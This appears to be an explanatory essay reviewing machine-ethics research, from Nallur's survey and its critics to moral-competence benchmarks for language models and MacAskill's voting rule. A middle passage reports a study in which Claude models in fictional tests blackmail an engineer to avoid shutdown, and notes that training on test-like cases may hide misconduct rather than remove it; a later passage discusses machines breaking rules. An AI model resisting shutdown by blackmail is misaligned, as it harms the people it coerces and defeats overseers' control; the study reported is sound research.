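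LaCroix and Luccioni go further and argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics, with or without dilemmas. Anyone who builds one assumes that moral facts exist and that people can know them, which many philosophers deny. Emotivists think that "lying is wrong" expresses an attitude and cannot be true or false, and error theorists think that all such claims are false.

This shows that the builders rely on a disputed assumption, but not that they must fail. LaCroix and Luccioni therefore add an argument meant to hold even if moral facts exist. A machine in use can encounter endless situations, and no dataset can cover all the rare ones. That is a good reason not to certify a robot as ethical just because it did well on a benchmark. But every test has this limit. A driving test covers only a few streets, yet the examiner still learns something when a candidate drives through a red light.

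Their practical advice is more persuasive. They want researchers to talk about values instead of ethics, and to state which values a model matches, whose they are, and in what context. Somebody can check a claim like "This robot reports missed doses when the home's nurses think it should", and a resident can object that she wasn't consulted.

### How researchers test moral reasoning now

Researchers are now having the same argument about large language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test these models' moral competence. Nallur's forecast was right, since 37 of the papers (54 percent) use artificial dilemmas. One dataset has more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem. All but one of the papers score the model's verdicts, and 52 compare them with a supposedly correct answer, often from crowdsourced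 judgements.

Nearly all the papers also present cases with the morally relevant facts already picked out. A typical question about the medicine robot would state that the resident has missed her heart pill and does not want anyone to know. A robot in a real home would have to notice the missed pill from a day's worth of sensor readings about meals, visitors and television. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper that gives a model raw information of this kind. Only three test whether a model can tell that it needs more information before it judges, which is the main difficulty in the burning room case.

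They propose that researchers use unfiltered information, assess the quality of a model's reasoning, and check whether its answers are reasonable and consistent. They also want researchers to test whether users can steer a model towards a different ethical framework. Consistency alone is a weak standard, since a machine can be consistently cruel. Reasonableness answers LaCroix's objection better because it does not require one correct verdict. Thoughtful people may disagree about whether the robot should report a missed vitamin, but none would let it lock the resident in her room until she took the vitamin. Only 10 of the 69 papers test for reasonableness.

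Another proposal, *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2025), assesses moral competence along several dimensions. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. A robot might report a missed heart pill because the resident is in danger, or only because the word "heart" appears in the record. Either way, it would pass a test that checks only its verdicts. A tester could tell the two apart by changing irrelevant details, such as the name of the drug, and relevant ones, such as the danger to the resident.

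The distinction matters most where people would rely on the model in untested cases. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives the example of allocating organ transplants.

Nallur complained that nobody had offered an alternative to dilemmas. These proposals offer alternatives, but researchers have not agreed on a test. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, researchers define moral competence differently in each benchmark and so reach different conclusions about what models can do.

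Fixed test cases have another weakness, whether or not moral facts exist, because newer models may have seen them in training. Of the 69 papers, 66 use fixed datasets. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, show in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) what can happen when a model trains on cases like those in the test. Their test puts a model in fictional dilemmas where hardly anyone would dispute the right answer, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

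Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations like those in the test. Its average rate of misconduct across three scenarios fell only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values. But they report that training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits, and they warn that such training can make misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

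A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, improved the test score just as much. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader automated assessment. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its released models, on cases like the test. That model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

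## How have critics, later surveys and Nallur himself built on it?

Nallur thinks none of the systems was robust across many situations or immune to its designer's biases, and he ends the survey with four recommendations. He wants ethical standards for particular domains, and a machine that handles new contexts by changing its credence in different ethical theories while staying consistent within each context. He also wants machines to explain their decisions, because he thinks nobody will trust a machine that cannot, even a perfect one. Finally, he says a machine's ethics must survive competition with machines that have other standards.

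He spends only a sentence or two on each. Explanation is the easiest to start with, because a constraint-based robot can already report which constraint stopped it. A resident can learn from that report which rule the robot followed, but not why she should accept the rule.

The case for domain-specific standards is that people expect different things of a car and a care robot. *Reading the ethicists*, a review of the journal's AI articles on the forum LessWrong, recommends the survey but makes a similar point against Nallur's hope for shared dilemmas. The reviewer argues that the solutions that make current systems behave ethically suit only their own domains, so a common test would be of little use for comparing them. The reviewer instead suggests a long list of ethical questions from which designers take the ones that apply. Designers of a car would turn "Is it better to kill one person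 or two?" into a crash scenario and could ignore the questions about medicine.

Competition is the hardest of the four. If a ticketing system keeps fares low during a flood, a rival program could buy up the cheap tickets and resell them at ten times the price. Nallur does not say how to protect an ethical machine from this kind of exploitation.

### Credence and MacAskill's voting rule

Nallur takes the idea of weighing theories by credence from the philosopher William MacAskill, but he conflates two of MacAskill's methods. MacAskill developed both in his 2014 thesis, which he discusses in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*. One method is to choose the option with the highest "expected choice-worthiness", which is the sum of the values that the theories give the option, each multiplied by the credence in that theory. This works only if each theory specifies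 how much better one option is than another, and if the theories' scales are comparable.

MacAskill proposed voting for cases where those conditions fail. The voting framework is meant to reach a decision when nobody can compare the theories with one another, but Nallur describes it as an attempt to make that comparison.

The voting method is the Borda rule. Each theory gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower, and the decision-maker multiplies the points by her credence in the theory. Suppose the medicine robot has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that puts health first and 0.4 in a theory that puts autonomy first. The health theory ranks reporting the missed dose (A) first, reminding the resident again (B) second and logging the incident (C) third. The autonomy theory ranks them B, C, A.

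| Option | Points from health theory (0.6) | Points from autonomy theory (0.4) | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: report | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B: remind again | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C: log | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The robot reminds her again, although the theory it gives more credence to ranks reporting higher. It chooses reminding because that option comes first or second in both rankings.

The methods that voting theorists consider best would instead choose reporting, because it beats each of the other options by 0.6 to 0.4 in head-to-head contests. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill and his co-authors reject those methods because, unlike the Borda rule, they can lead a person who becomes more confident in a theory to a choice that is worse according to that theory.

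It has a different flaw. The robot can reverse its choice when it loses an option that neither theory ranked first. If it has no way to log the incident, reporting scores 0.6 and reminding 0.4, so reporting wins. MacAskill told Muehlhauser that every voting method he could borrow has this kind of problem, and that people have to live with it. He did find a remedy for a related problem, in which an option gains points when somebody splits a lower-ranked option into two versions. The remedy gives each option a size, and the two versions divide the original's size between them. A robot's designer would have to choose the sizes.

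Nallur also uses credence for a purpose that MacAskill's argument does not support. A person's credence in a theory should change when she hears a good argument for or against it. Nallur wants it to change when the machine enters a new context, but moving a robot from a hospital ward to a road provides no evidence about whether consequentialism is true. The robot could keep its credences fixed and still behave differently, because each theory would rank the options differently in each place. Nallur seems to want a separate set of weights for each context, which may be sensible, but somebody would have to justify those weights.

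### Bauer's additions

In a commentary on the survey for the same issue, the philosopher William Bauer says that Nallur concentrates on how individual machines treat the people and machines around them, and leaves out the large social systems in which they operate. An automated trading program, for instance, raises questions about the whole economy. The criticism is mostly fair, although Nallur writes that a group's norms need to be ethical collectively as well as individually.

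Bauer agrees that each domain needs its own standards, but he wants general principles too, because some machines will work in several domains. He also reads Nallur as recommending a contest in which people build many kinds of moral machine and see which does best. But in the relevant sentence, Nallur asks only that an ethical machine survive among others, and a ruthless machine might do that very well. Bauer recognises that the winner would depend on how people judged success.

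He mainly adds theories that the survey omits, including virtue ethics. Howard and Muntean's virtuous machine would learn from examples of good conduct. A medicine robot built this way would train on many cases of good carers dealing with a refusal, and would choose the response that best fitted the pattern. It could contain rules, but they would matter less than the dispositions it had learned. This could make Nallur's demand for explanation hard to meet, because a resident told that "a good carer would do this" would not learn which facts about her case mattered.

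Bauer proposes a two-level utilitarian machine, based on a theory by the philosopher R. M. Hare. At the first level, the machine follows everyday rules that generally promote happiness. When no rule fits and it has enough time and information, it moves to the second level, where it calculates which action would produce the most happiness and stores the answer as a new rule. The medicine robot might have a rule for missed heart pills but none for a resident who skips a sedative to stay awake for her grandson's visit. In her case, it would estimate the effects of each possible response and choose the best.

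Lucas and Comstock's machine reverses the order, calculating first and using rules only if time runs out. It could abandon a good rule because it estimated the consequences badly, whereas Bauer's could keep following a harmful rule even with plenty of time to detect the harm.

Leben based the Rawlsian machine, which he proposed for self-driving cars, on John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls argues that people who did not know who they were going to be would choose to protect whoever ends up worst off. Leben's algorithm finds the lowest payoff under each action and picks the action where that payoff is highest. If actions tie, it compares their next-lowest payoffs.

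Suppose the pedestrian has a 10 percent chance of survival and the passenger 99 percent if the car drives straight on, and the chances are 60 and 45 percent if it swerves. The Rawlsian car swerves, because the worst-off person then has a 45 percent chance instead of 10. A car that maximised the expected number of survivors would drive straight on, since 1.09 is more than 1.05. Bauer praises the Rawlsian approach for not sacrificing one person's interests for those of others. But the same rule would impose large losses on a hundred people to raise the worst-off person's chance by one percentage point.

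*Reading the ethicists* dismisses Bauer's utilitarian and virtue-based proposals as self-advertisement and says people clearly should not build AI that uses either theory, but gives no argument. A better objection is that Bauer adds to the disagreement Nallur found without offering a way to settle it. He leaves open how to test his machines, though he suggests that dilemmas could be part of the answer.

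Bauer comes closer to a solution when he turns to political theory. He draws on Himmelreich, who argues that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about ethics, that individuals should sometimes make their own choices, and that it matters who has the authority to regulate. A government might let passengers choose some of a car's driving settings, for example. On this approach, the care home would ask who may decide whether the robot reports a missed dose, rather than which ethical theory is true. The home could answer that question even while its residents and staff still disagreed about moral philosophy.

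### How later surveys used it

Later reviewers have used Nallur's survey mainly as a guide to earlier work. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Ajay Vishwanath, Louise Dennis and Marija Slavkovik discuss it as one of three earlier reviews, but they follow the search method of Tolmeijer and colleagues, whose review they consider the only systematic one. They wanted to cover reinforcement learning, which has a single entry in Nallur's first table.

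Their search of seven databases returned 605 results. They give two totals for the papers they kept, 62 in the introduction and 48 where they describe the selection. Their table of ethical theories lists 43 different papers, which fits the smaller total better. The number of papers they found rose each year from 2020 and was highest in 2023, the last full year they covered.

Most of these papers change the reward function, the part of a program that scores its behaviour. A team might give a care robot one reward when the resident takes her pill and another when it respects her refusal. Other teams treat ethics as a constraint and penalise the program for entering a forbidden state.

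In their review, Vishwanath and colleagues classify 11 papers as consequentialist, 12 as deontological and 4 as virtue ethics. Thirteen take their values from human experts, including two that are also counted under a theory. The consequentialist figure is approximate, because the reviewers generally used that label when a paper did not mention explicit rules or norms. Most papers did not state their ethical assumptions. The reviewers urge researchers to say whose ethics a program is learning, and warn against "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods that come from the developers' own moral judgements. Nallur's worry about designer bias therefore applies to machines that learn as well as to those that follow rules.

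Nallur's complaint about testing also held up. Very few teams shared a test setting, and teams generally compared an ethical program with one that had no ethics instead of with a rival approach. The only widely used type of test was the fair sharing of resources among several agents. Two papers used a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts is wrong. Four papers, all by one team, used a game in which agents find rubbish in their way and must learn to put it in a bin instead of throwing it at each other. Beating an amoral program at Pac-Man shows that a program can learn a restriction, but not that it can weigh a resident's health against her privacy.

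Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) make even less use of Nallur's survey in *Computational Machine Ethics*. They list it among the reviews that cover the field in technical detail, but not among the four that they say inspired their own. Instead of his grid of techniques and domains, they use the stages of a decision: where the ethical guidance comes from, how the machine uses it, and how researchers evaluate the result.

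This allows for things that Nallur's tables leave out. Zhong and colleagues list seven works under virtue ethics, four of them from after 2020, so researchers have begun to fill one of the gaps that Bauer identified. Under evaluation, they separate performance measured against an ethical theory from performance measured against people's judgments of what is right. LaCroix's criticism of moral benchmarks depends on this distinction, which Nallur's columns for user studies and simulations do not record.

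However, their classification does not settle the older disagreements. They put the Asimov robot under rules, whereas Nallur calls it consequentialist, as do Tolmeijer and colleagues.

### Nallur's later position

By 2023 Nallur had changed his view of how a machine should choose between ethical theories. *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, which he wrote with Dennis and colleagues, sets out the views of Nallur, Dennis, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord, who built the early logic-based governor. Earlier systems or arguments by all four appear in the field's surveys.

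Nallur now wants a machine to have several methods of reasoning and to be able to switch between them. This would let engineers replace an old method with a better one without rebuilding everything around it. When the methods disagree, he thinks the machine should choose the principle that its immediate stakeholders prefer for that kind of case. He is also more critical of HERA, which he had praised for its flexibility, because it lets a person choose the principle and so gives no insight into what a robot would do on its own when principles conflict.

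His example is a telepresence robot, which follows an elderly person with a camera and microphone so that relatives or carers can be present remotely. A carer may need to see a patient who expects privacy in her bedroom. In a lounge, the camera also affects the other residents. A robot that reasons about duties may switch the camera off where a utilitarian robot would leave it on. Nallur reports that medical experts and carers say specific, measurable features of a case decide which value should come first.

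This is better than changing credences, because a resident can consistently prefer privacy in her bedroom and safety in the lounge, but it would be odd for her to believe in a different moral theory in each room. But Nallur says little about what happens when stakeholders disagree, as when a daughter wants the camera on and her mother wants it off. They could vote, and *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* examines Borda voting as a way for machines to handle the different values in a society. In a family, though, four anxious children could outvote their mother about a camera in her own bedroom.

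Nallur also thinks a machine should sometimes break rules. People do this to help one another, which researchers call pro-social rule breaking. If the robot is forbidden to film in the bedroom but hears the resident fall there, most people would probably want it to look. He concedes that a machine able to ignore one method of reasoning could ignore all of them, and suggests that people consider this when deciding how much autonomy to give it.

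Bringsjord and Govindarajulu want much tighter control. They argue that any artificial agent that is powerful, autonomous and intelligent is dangerous, and they propose four steps to make one safe:

1. Choose an ethical theory, and a specific code that falls under it.
2. Express it in formal logic, so that software can prove what the machine ought to do.
3. Build this reasoning into the operating system, where other programs cannot bypass it.
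4. Install the whole system in the machine.

In one thought experiment, the robots in a freight yard follow the principle of double effect. When a runaway train is about to destroy five robots, another robot flips a switch so that the train destroys only one. A checker can confirm every step of the robot's reasoning.

Nallur objects to the first step, choosing one theory in advance. He argues that it leaves out much of the problem, because several principles usually apply to a real case and people themselves waver between them. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu admit that they have no finished solution and that the main theories contradict one another. They also worry that more powerful, unethical machines could overpower theirs. Nallur made the same point about competition in his 2020 paper.

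The four also disagree about machine learning. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say a machine cannot acquire ethics from machine learning alone, because ethical principles are statements and the method learns only from data about the past. Dennis thinks learning may be enough in some settings if the training data are suitable. Her view looks stronger now that language models train on text that includes stated principles. Kutasov and colleagues also changed a model's conduct through training, though without the kind of guarantee that Bringsjord and Govindarajulu want.

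Bringsjord and Govindarajulu present as a theorem the claim that artificial moral agents already exist. Nallur and Dennis accept that this follows from the chosen definitions, but doubt that they capture what most writers mean by a moral agent.

Dennis's main argument is that correct reasoning is not enough, because people can make mistakes when they describe the world to the machine. Suppose a smart home follows the principle of double effect and has to light the way out of a burning house at night. If an engineer has listed using electricity as a harm, and the software treats it as an intended result of switching on the lights, the principle forbids switching them on and the family must escape in the dark, even though every step of the proof could be valid.

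She therefore wants engineers to check the descriptions as well as the logic. Model checking can help, although it covers only a finite model of the situation. She also wants better benchmarks for comparing systems, since the existing ones are small, ad hoc collections of examples. Such benchmarks could catch the fault in the smart home without settling any dispute about moral theory, so LaCroix's objection has less force against them.

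Nallur and colleagues agree that most current machines whose decisions have ethical effects should use formal methods, backed by testing, consultation with stakeholders and monitoring after deployment, and that the designers remain morally responsible for what they build. But Nallur concludes that nobody can say scientifically which mechanism is best, because there are so few shared problems and accepted solutions. He also says there may never be a deterministic way to choose between principles.

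Nallur has kept working on the survey's open questions. His 2024 work with Ramanayake on the medicine robot uses virtue ethics. In the same year, he and Slavkovik helped organise a track on implementing ethical reasoning at the EUMAS conference in Dublin. The *Call for Papers* invited work on benchmarks, ethical traditions from outside the West, whether anyone can guarantee or verify ethical behaviour in software, and whether machines could make moral decisions without implementing any normative theory.
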